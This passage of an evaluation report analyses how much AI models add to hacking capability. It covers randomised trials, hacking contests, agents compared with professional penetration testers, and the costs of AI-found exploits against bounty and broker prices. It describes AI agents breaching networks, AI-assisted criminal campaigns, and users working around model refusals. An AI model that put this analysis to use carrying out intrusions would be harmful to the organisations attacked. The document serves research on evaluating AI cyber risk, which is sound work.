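Finally, participants need time to learn their tools. Someone who has never opened Metasploit won't get much out of it in an hour. Similarly, one interviewee expected AI to give little uplift to a complete novice who had never used it, but thought that person might succeed after six months of learning. Training only one group would bias the result. The right amount of training depends on which attacker the experiment represents, since a bored teenager may give up after an evening while a gang can practise for months.

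### Four groups instead of two

A trial can measure how much AI adds to existing hacking tools by comparing a group that has the tools with a group that has both the tools and AI. To find out whether AI complements the tools or replaces them, researchers need four groups: one with neither, one with only the tools, one with only AI, and one with both.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No security tools** | Web search | Web search and AI |
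| **Security tools** | Web search, Kali Linux, public exploits and training | The same, plus AI |

The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. In the invented complements example from earlier, tools alone gave a 30 per cent success rate and tools with AI gave 60 per cent. A trial would need about 80 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that 30-point uplift at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting the 15-point interaction would take about 920 people, because the interaction is half as large and its estimate contains the random error of four groups instead of two.

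Few researchers can recruit that many people. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would raise the required number of participants from 920 to about 1,560.

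The group with AI but no tools is also becoming hard to create, because an agent with internet access can install Nmap and Metasploit itself. Organisers could block the downloads, but they would then be testing a restricted agent that few attackers would use.

A large trial also takes longer, and the model can change while it runs. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused many more requests after an update, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If some participants use the model before such a change and others use it after, the trial no longer measures the effect of one system.

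### Early trials against web search

The first experiments compared chatbots with web search. In June 2023, DFRLab had people with different levels of technical experience play cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources. The Atlantic Council report on it suggests that AI helped novices produce working code and commands more quickly, but that they were ill-equipped to notice when the model was wrong.

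Meta ran a larger test of its Llama 3 model with 62 employees, half of whom had hacking experience (*CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). Each person first attempted a hacking challenge with only the open internet, then a different one with the model as well. Each challenge had four phases, and no novice completed all four within an hour, with or without the model.

Meta's researchers compared how quickly people completed the phases in each of the two stages and found no statistically significant difference for novices or experts. If the model had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about a third of the time for novices (p = 0.34) and three-quarters of the time for experts (p = 0.75).

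The order of the two stages makes the result hard to interpret. Everyone used the model second, so it could have looked more helpful because of practice or less helpful because of tiredness. The second challenge may also have been easier or harder than the first. Meta's researchers acknowledge that they can't soundly conclude from this design whether the model caused any improvement. They could have avoided both problems by giving half the participants the model first and varying which challenge came first.

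*Script Kiddie Uplift* reports a clearer effect. In the study, 38 novices made 101 task attempts across eight scenarios. People with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than people with only the internet. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 1.71 steps, so the gain could be small but is unlikely to be zero. The group with AI-written code completed more steps in seven of the eight scenarios.

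The uplift of 0.88 steps is relative to web search. Ready-made code written by people might have helped just as much, since script kiddies relied on such code long before AI. A third group given human-written scripts for the same tasks would show how much of the uplift depended on AI. Even if those scripts worked equally well, AI could still help with tasks that no published script covers.

### The RAND trial

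The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a much fuller trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers recruited 157 people of varying skill, all less skilled than expert hackers. They gave half of them AI and assigned the rest to control groups without it.

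Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions from the start of an attack to its end. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. People in the AI group used chatbots based on leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had eight hours for the tasks.

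AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effect of AI was larger for novices than for participants with a technical background.

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share who completed the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed gain among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

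AI may have had an effect even where the results weren't statistically significant. Suppose half the participants were novices and about 30 per cent of them completed the easiest chain. With around 39 novices in each group, the margin of error would be about 20 points, so the trial could easily miss a real gain of 18 points. The margin on the 13-point difference between novices and technical participants would be almost 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence that novices gained more as limited.

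The speed figures have another weakness because they cover only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, but slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed. The figures could then understate how much time AI saved people who would have finished anyway.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, and did less to improve their performance across all tasks. A short course or a good tutorial might provide some of the same help, so the result depends heavily on how much instruction the control group received.

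In their summary, Aguirre and colleagues say only that the control groups had no AI access. They don't specify there whether those participants had web search, Kali Linux or published exploits. The 18-point gain could therefore be uplift over people with no tools, over people with existing tools, or over something in between. If the control group had few tools, the gain over people with existing tools could be smaller if the chatbots replaced those tools, or larger if they helped novices use them.

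The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those (a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more further attempts. Criminals who know how to get around the safeguards might have lost less time. But a novice using an ordinary chatbot would also face refusals, so removing them from the experiment would have overstated the uplift for novices.

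### Claude Code on the same challenges

The trial's results were soon out of date. In June 2026, a month after RAND published them, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code had solved all the same challenges using two newer Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each challenge took less than an hour, and together they cost less than $20 in model fees. The researchers used simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in mainly when a program stopped responding.

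Almost all technical participants with some cybersecurity background had failed to complete the harder challenges within eight hours, even with a chatbot. The main change was that an agent did the work, so people no longer had to follow a chatbot's advice, type the commands and work out what went wrong.

This is strong evidence of what the agent can do, but it isn't a randomised estimate of uplift, because the researchers didn't randomly assign beginners to work with or without Claude Code. They ran the agent themselves, on challenges they already knew. They compared it with people who had taken part months earlier under different conditions, and both the models and the way of using them had changed since. One model also used progress that a different model had left on a target, so at least one result wasn't a fresh attempt.

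A randomised trial might not change the conclusion much for the harder challenges. If almost nobody can solve them without AI and almost everyone can with Claude Code, the uplift is close to the maximum of 100 percentage points. A few months of extra experience or slightly different conditions wouldn't explain such a gap. It's unclear how many beginners could get the agent working. Sperisen and colleagues think some non-technical people would find installing it daunting, although a chatbot can help them.

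Some people did complete the easiest chain without AI, so researchers could use it to measure uplift. They could give one group of beginners Claude Code on a Kali machine, and another group the same machine with a short course and no AI. They could also run a scanner and Metasploit automatically to see how many of the challenges these tools can solve without a person or an AI model.

These challenges had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include them. AISI has since used a more demanding test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. AISI had strengthened the network's security and hadn't planted a route for the attacker to find, which makes the result more relevant to real companies. But no group of people attacked the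 same network with ordinary tools for comparison, so the result measures the models' capability rather than what they add to existing tools.

### Hack The Box's 1,078 teams

Competitions can have far more participants than trials. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and sells security training, held a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. People supervised the agents, which connected to the contest through the Model Context Protocol. The human-only teams are close to a tool baseline, because entrants in such contests normally use ordinary hacking tools.

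Different ways of counting give very different results:

- AI teams were about 1.6 times as likely to solve at least one challenge (87 of 120, against 441 of 958).
- Among teams that solved at least one, AI teams solved about 1.7 times as many (27 per cent of the challenges, against 16 per cent).
- The headline figure is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate.

Hack The Box calculated the last figure by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate on each challenge, then averaging the ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. For example, if 40 per cent of AI teams and 20 per cent of human teams solve one challenge, and 5 per cent and 1 per cent solve another, the ratios are 2 and 5. Their average is 3.5, but the AI teams solved only 2.1 times as many challenges per team.

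The advantage was smaller among better teams.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times |
| Top 25 per cent | 2.84 times |
| Top 10 per cent | 2.3 times |
| Top 5 per cent | 1.69 times |

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. This is weak evidence that the best people are still better than the best AI users, because there were eight times as many human-only teams and so a greater chance that one of them would be exceptional. If Hack The Box took the top 5 per cent of each group separately, its results for elite AI teams come from six teams.

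Top AI teams were about 4.1 times as fast as their human-only counterparts. Accounts of the contest differ on speed across the whole field. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43 per cent faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that the weaker AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. These figures count only the teams that solved a challenge, so an AI team that slowly solves more challenges can look worse than a human team that gives up.

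The bigger problem is that teams chose whether to use AI. Setting up an agent takes skill and effort, while many of the human-only teams may have entered out of curiosity, since more than half solved nothing. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at a later Hack The Box event had agents. The strongest teams there were the most likely to use AI, so comparing users with non-users can attribute those teams' existing skill to AI. If the same was true of NeuroGrid, its results overstate uplift.

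Some of the AI teams also involved very little human work. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes entering an agent that finished fifth among the AI entrants and captured 38 of the 45 hidden flags. The agent's owner solved nothing by hand, and only started the agent, watched it and encouraged it to try something else when it gave up. For an entry like that, the contest compares an agent with people and doesn't measure how much AI helps a person.

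The results also combine attacks with other kinds of work. AI's advantage was largest in secure coding (5.15 times) and smallest in forensics (1.68 times), the examination of evidence left by an attack. Neither is mainly about breaking into systems, so the overall ratio would be a poor estimate of how much AI helps attackers even without self-selection.

### Agents against professional testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professional penetration testers with six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a new system that divides the work among several agents. They all looked for vulnerabilities in a real university network of about 8,000 machines.

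ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82 per cent of its reports were correct. It did well at checking large numbers of machines and following several leads at once, but struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. Some versions cost less per hour than a professional. Existing agents such as Codex did worse than most of the professionals, so ARTEMIS's scaffold made a large difference.

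Professional testers have both tools and years of practice, so beating most of them is stronger evidence of skill than beating novices with a search engine. But no group of professionals used ARTEMIS, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would add to their work. A system could add more by finding a few flaws that a professional would miss than by finding nine that the professional would have found anyway, which would mostly save time.

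Ten professionals on one network are also too few to give a reliable ranking. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed activity they would normally have stopped, so the test was a poor measure of whether an agent could avoid detection.

A person with a simple tool can still outperform an AI agent. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten laboratory challenges based on real vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were generally good at them when given a clear target, but did worse with less direction. SC Media describes a separate real case in which an agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour but failed to find out how someone had misused a company's cloud machine. A human analyst gained full access within about five minutes by using a directory fuzzer, a program that tries long lists of likely web addresses,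 to find a control page that still had its default password.

The agent could have run the same program, so the analyst's advantage was deciding to use it. This is only one case, and newer agents may make better choices, but it shows why experiments should compare agents with people who have ordinary tools. An analyst with only a web browser might have taken much longer, which would have made the agent's failure look less striking.

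### Successes without a control group

Some of the best-known evidence about novices comes from individual successes. For example, engineers at Anthropic with no security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. To test this in a trial, the company would have to recruit similar engineers, choose at random who gets the model, give the others debuggers, fuzzers and the same time, and count every attempt.

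*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) compares one computer science student's results using AI with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same five challenges in an Austrian competition. The student had no hacking experience and worked with an AI agent system that could use tools such as Nmap. She was also one of the two researchers and had about six years' experience of working with computer systems, so she wasn't a typical beginner. Only 31 per cent of the comparison group said they had no experience of using AI in their work, so that group wasn't free of AI either. Schachner and Wachter rightly avoided statistical tests, because one person can't represent all novices.

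A single success can still be informative if the baseline is close to zero. Almost no untrained person could write a working exploit for a new flaw overnight with a fuzzer and a debugger, so one engineer doing it with AI is good evidence of some uplift. This reasoning doesn't apply to guessing a weak password or running a public exploit, which beginners could already do.

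## Security prices as a measure of what AI adds

Trials that measure uplift are slow and expensive, and AI models can improve before the results come out. Comparing prices is quicker but rougher. A company can hire a penetration tester to find its weaknesses, or offer a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw in its software. Exploit brokers buy exploits from the people who write them and resell them, often to governments. If an AI model produces the same result, evaluators can compare its cost with these prices and with the cost of running a fuzzer.

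The saving from AI is the price of the cheapest existing alternative minus the cost of using AI. If a tester would charge $1,000 to find a flaw and finding it with a model costs $400, the saving is $600.

### Cost per success

A fair comparison has to count everything the AI result cost:

cost per success = (model use + computing + human checking) ÷ confirmed results

The costs include failed attempts, and a result counts only once someone has confirmed that it is real.

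In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on about a thousand runs, or up to $20 a run on average. The run that found the 27-year-old crash bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Someone else looking for a similar flaw would probably have to pay for failed runs too. If each run costs $20 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the expected cost is $20 ÷ 0.001 = $20,000.

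Even that figure is uncertain, because it is based on one success. If the runs were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of success would extend from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The expected cost could then range from $3,600 to $790,000.

The same runs produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, each cost at most $500 on average. That average is the better figure for a company that wants to fix as many flaws as possible. An attacker who needs to crash any OpenBSD machine, and has no use for lesser bugs, would still pay up to $20,000.

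None of these figures includes the cost of human checking, and Anthropic doesn't publish what it pays contractors to check its reports. If each of the 40 findings took four hours to check at $60 an hour, checking would add $9,600. If 30 of them turned out to be real, the cost would rise from $500 per reported finding to about $990 per confirmed finding.

Checking a reported flaw costs less when a program can do it. AddressSanitizer confirms memory errors automatically, and Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in FFmpeg at the time of writing. Other flaws need more human judgement. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tested Mythos Preview, warns that models produce many speculative findings, and that dismissing each one takes people's time and model fees.

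Sometimes human time is nearly the whole cost. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. The work took six hours, which would be worth $360 at $60 an hour. As with the OpenBSD run, the cost of one success gives little indication of how many other beginners would have to try before one of them found something.

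### FFmpeg at three prices

Anthropic spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs of Mythos Preview over FFmpeg. The runs found the 16-year-old video flaw and several other important ones, three of which FFmpeg's developers fixed in version 8.1. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws the runs found in total, so the cost per flaw is unknown.

depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* reports a cheaper search. The company, which sells an AI security agent, had no access to Mythos Preview and used other models. Its agent found 21 new vulnerabilities for about $1,000 and produced an input to prove each one. According to The Next Web, nine have official vulnerability numbers and FFmpeg's developers have fixed the rest.

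Google's fuzzing campaign of 2012 to 2014 gives a rough price for doing similar work without AI. The estimate below assumes that the campaign's 500 to 2,000 processor cores ran continuously for two years and cost 2 cents an hour each.

| Search of FFmpeg | Cost | Results | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's fuzzers | $175,000–$700,000 (estimate) | 1,120 fixes | $160–$630 |
| Mythos Preview | about $10,000 | No total published | – |
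| depthfirst's agent | about $1,000 | 21 vulnerabilities | $48 |

The fuzzers' price per vulnerability would be higher, because many of the 1,120 bugs had no effect on security. The fuzzers also went first, when there were more easy flaws to find, while depthfirst's agent searched code that fuzzers, Big Sleep and Mythos Preview had already searched. This suggests that AI is now much cheaper than fuzzing for finding the next flaw in FFmpeg, though depthfirst doesn't say whether its $1,000 includes staff time or earlier searches that failed.

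The gap between depthfirst's and Anthropic's costs matters for judging a new model because the money it appears to save depends on the baseline. Mythos Preview might appear to save an attacker a great deal compared with Google's fuzzers, but it may save nothing on this task compared with depthfirst's agent, which found 21 flaws for $1,000 using models already on sale. However, the two searches found different flaws, and neither company reports what the other's agent would have found for the same money.

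Researchers have sometimes spent little on running the existing tools. At 2 cents per CPU-hour, the 150 CPU-hours of AFL that Google Project Zero ran on SQLite cost $3. Park and Yun ran the fuzzer Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours, which would have cost about $70 even if it used all 48 cores of one of their servers. A comparison at equal cost would have let the fuzzers run far longer, though this might not have changed the result for V8, which Google fuzzes continuously on a large scale.

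### Bounties as income

Park and Yun's AI system, AFuzz, found 40 bugs, and Google paid $35,000 in bounties for four of them (two at $11,000, one at $8,000 and one at $5,000). Park and Yun don't report the total cost of the search. In their smaller tests, each past bug that the system started from cost about $19 at the default level of effort and $25 to $28 at the highest. At those rates, the 750 past bugs in the main search would have cost between $14,000 and $21,000. Sorting all 3,146 collected bugs beforehand, at $1.60 each, could have added about $5,000.

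The bounties therefore probably exceeded the model fees by between $9,000 and $21,000. This difference would pay for 150 to 350 hours of work at $60 an hour. Building the system, which has 28,000 lines of code, may well have taken longer, but Park and Yun could reuse it for another search.

The cost per success depends heavily on what counts as a success. Excluding the three duplicates, AFuzz cost roughly $390 to $700 per new bug. It cost $3,600 to $6,500 per bug that earned a bounty, which is the more relevant range for attackers.

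The average cost per bug can also be much lower than the cost of finding one more. In one test, a simple version of AFuzz found eight bugs for $1,189, an average of $149 each, and the full version found nine for $2,846, an average of $316. The ninth bug cost an extra $1,657. That is the relevant figure for deciding whether to pay for the full version, although a difference of one bug could easily be chance.

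*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. Companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. The agents had up to three attempts per case to find a flaw, without being told what to look for. The table shows the four agents that found the most valuable flaws, with model fees for all 40 cases, including failures.

| Agent | Flaws found | Bounties | Model fees | Fees per flaw |
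|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 5 | $3,720 | $123 | $25 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 | $35 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | $185 | $93 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | $1,080 | $66 | $66 |

Codex with o3 found $30 worth of bounties for every dollar of model fees. The models tested were from early 2025, so current ones would probably find many more. But the researchers chose promising targets and set up the software for the agents by hand, and adding a system or task took up to tens of hours. At $60 an hour, 20 hours of preparation costs $1,200, nearly ten times Codex's fees for the whole test.

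BountyBench's headline totals are also too high as a measure of income. BountyBench reports that agents found $9,700 worth of flaws and fixed $69,508 worth. Both totals are sums across all eight agents, so a flaw that several agents fixed is counted several times. A company pays for the same fix only once, and the best single agent's fixes were worth $14,422.

### An agent's hour and a tester's hour

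Penetration testers usually sell their time, so researchers have compared their hourly cost with that of AI. Lin and colleagues report that some versions of their agent system, ARTEMIS, cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The version that came second in their test cost $59 an hour. The $18 version came seventh, and only 55 per cent of its reports were valid.

Cost per success gives a better comparison than hourly rates. Lin and colleagues scored each agent on its first ten hours. The ten professionals had up to ten hours of active work and produced 69 valid findings in total, counting repeats.

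| | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper ARTEMIS | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| Dearer ARTEMIS | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional, at $60 an hour | $600 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Average professional, at the fee the study paid | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 |

Two of the professionals found 13 valid flaws each, which is $46 per finding at $60 an hour. That is less than the more expensive version of ARTEMIS cost per finding, though one of the two had done a lot of research before the timed work began. The table also counts all findings equally. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS found mostly less serious flaws than the more expensive one, so its low cost per finding is partly misleading.

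The $60 is an average American tester's salary divided by working hours, so it leaves out the management, insurance and profit that a client also pays for when hiring a security firm. The agents' costs leave out the labour of the researcher who watched each agent the whole time, ready to stop it. Paying the researcher $60 an hour would raise the cheaper version's hourly cost from $18 to $78. A criminal who didn't care about damaging the network could avoid this expense.

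Palo Alto Networks makes a larger claim about testers' time. According to Epoch AI, the company said that models including Mythos Preview did "the equivalent of a full year's worth of penetration testing effort" in under three weeks. That would be at least 17 times as fast, but it doesn't show that the testing cost less, because the claim includes neither the number of staff nor the model fees. If 20 engineers spent those three weeks running the models and checking results, they put in 60 weeks of work, more than one tester does in a year.

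### What a Cairn breach costs

Attackers' own spending is harder to establish. Reuters reported that one operator used Cairn to breach more than 100 companies for a few thousand dollars. If the operator spent $5,000 attacking over 1,200 websites, each breach cost about $50, including the money spent on failed attacks.

The headline of Sela's report on another Cairn campaign gives a figure of $25 a company, which may be the cost per attempt rather than per breach. If each of that campaign's 105 projects cost $25, the total was about $2,600, or $97 for each of the 27 companies breached. The operator also typed 1,951 prompts. If each took a minute, that was about 33 hours of work. At a tester's wage, that time would be worth almost $2,000 and would bring the cost per breach to about $170.

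Costs probably varied widely between victims. Zorz reports that individual operations in the Cairn espionage campaign lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. An average of $50 across thousands of small online shops would be a poor estimate of the cost of breaking into a particular defence company.

Criminals already sell access to company networks, sometimes for as little as $100. An AI breach costing $50 to $170 saves little or nothing compared with that price, but it saves more than $2,500 compared with the $2,700 that brokers asked on average in late 2024.

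### What the money pays for

These comparisons assume that the buyer gets the same thing from a person, a tool or a model, which is often untrue.

A bounty pays for a report that follows the company's rules. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Hacktron used Claude models to help break into OpenAI's discussion forum. From there they took over employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the company's internal code, all in less than 72 hours. They reported this, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI said the award covered only the flaw in its own systems, because its bounty programme excluded the forum.

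A competitor or a foreign intelligence agency might have paid far more than $6,500 for that access. A bounty is a poor estimate of what a flaw is worth to an attacker. It can be low because the finder has few lawful buyers and also gets publicity and avoids prosecution.

An exploit broker pays for exclusivity as well as for working code. If someone else finds the flaw and reports it, the developers will probably fix it and the exploit will lose much of its value. If one AI agent can find a flaw for $50, another agent may find it next week. A cheap exploit from a model might therefore be worth much less to a broker than one that took a specialist months, even if both work equally well today.

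A security tester sells a report that a client can show to its insurer or regulator, and takes responsibility for the work. An AI agent that finds the same flaws provides neither, so a company may keep paying testers even when AI is cheaper. Attackers would never buy these services, so comparing the cost of AI with the price of a legitimate test overstates how much AI saves them.

Attackers also face legal risk and the trouble of cashing out, so a success can be cheap to obtain and still not worth having.

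Attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, avoid some of these problems because their results have a cash value. Anthropic reports that AI agents found two new flaws in such contracts, with exploits worth $3,694 in a simulation. One of the agents, built on GPT-5, cost $3,476 in model fees, leaving a profit of $218. In a separate test on 405 contracts, the models stole $550.1 million in simulation. That total doesn't measure what an attacker could earn, because Anthropic chose contracts it already knew were vulnerable. Like the $50 figure for the OpenBSD run, it leaves out the cost of searching code that has no flaws to find.

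### Prices in 2026

AI can also change the prices that researchers compare it with. Suppose a company has $1 million a year for bounties and pays $10,000 for each of 100 flaws. If AI lets people report 400 equally serious flaws, the company must cut the reward to $2,500, spend $4 million or turn valid reports away. Using a model to find a flaw for $2,000 would save $8,000 compared with the original reward, but only $500 compared with the $2,500 reward.

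Both savings can be correct. The old price measures the effect of AI as a whole, as a baseline from a fixed date does. The new price is better for judging the next model.

Prices could also rise. Once AI has found the easy flaws, the remaining ones may take more runs to find, and companies worried about AI attacks may offer higher rewards. Because each company sets its own bounties, they can stay the same for years while the cost of finding flaws falls.

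The clearest sign of change in 2026 is in what companies ask bug hunters to submit. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google overhauled its bounty programme in April after receiving a large number of AI-generated submissions. Google now wants a short input that reproduces the flaw instead of a long written explanation. Long explanations are no longer good evidence that someone has found a real flaw, because AI has made them easy to produce. The change moves some of the work of checking from Google to the people who send reports, but it doesn't show whether bounties for real flaws have fallen.

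Exploit brokers usually keep their deals private, and there seems to be no reliable public record of how their prices moved in 2026. A fall in the price of browser exploits would be good evidence that AI had made them easier to produce. A steady price would be harder to interpret, because demand could have risen along with supply.

### Cheaper attacks and more harmful ones

Prices are best at showing which option a buyer would choose to get one more result. If an agent finds one more FFmpeg flaw for $48 and the cheapest alternative costs several hundred dollars, people who want such flaws have a good reason to switch to the agent.

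Prices are a poor measure of harm. BountyBench acknowledges that its dollar figures don't account for the damage attackers could do with the exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned a known Linux flaw, which a fuzzer had found, into a working exploit for under $1,000. That cost would be the same whether defenders used the result to decide what to patch first or an attacker used it to take over a company's servers.

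The effect of cheaper exploits on crime depends on whether the old price was stopping anyone. In the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, a gang that might pay $10,000 to $50,000 for an exploit causes about $10 million of damage a year. Free exploits would save the gang money but wouldn't necessarily lead it to attack more often. A teenager with $100 could not have bought the exploit, so an AI model that writes one for $50 could lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. A measure based on the exploit's price would count the same gain for the gang and the teenager.
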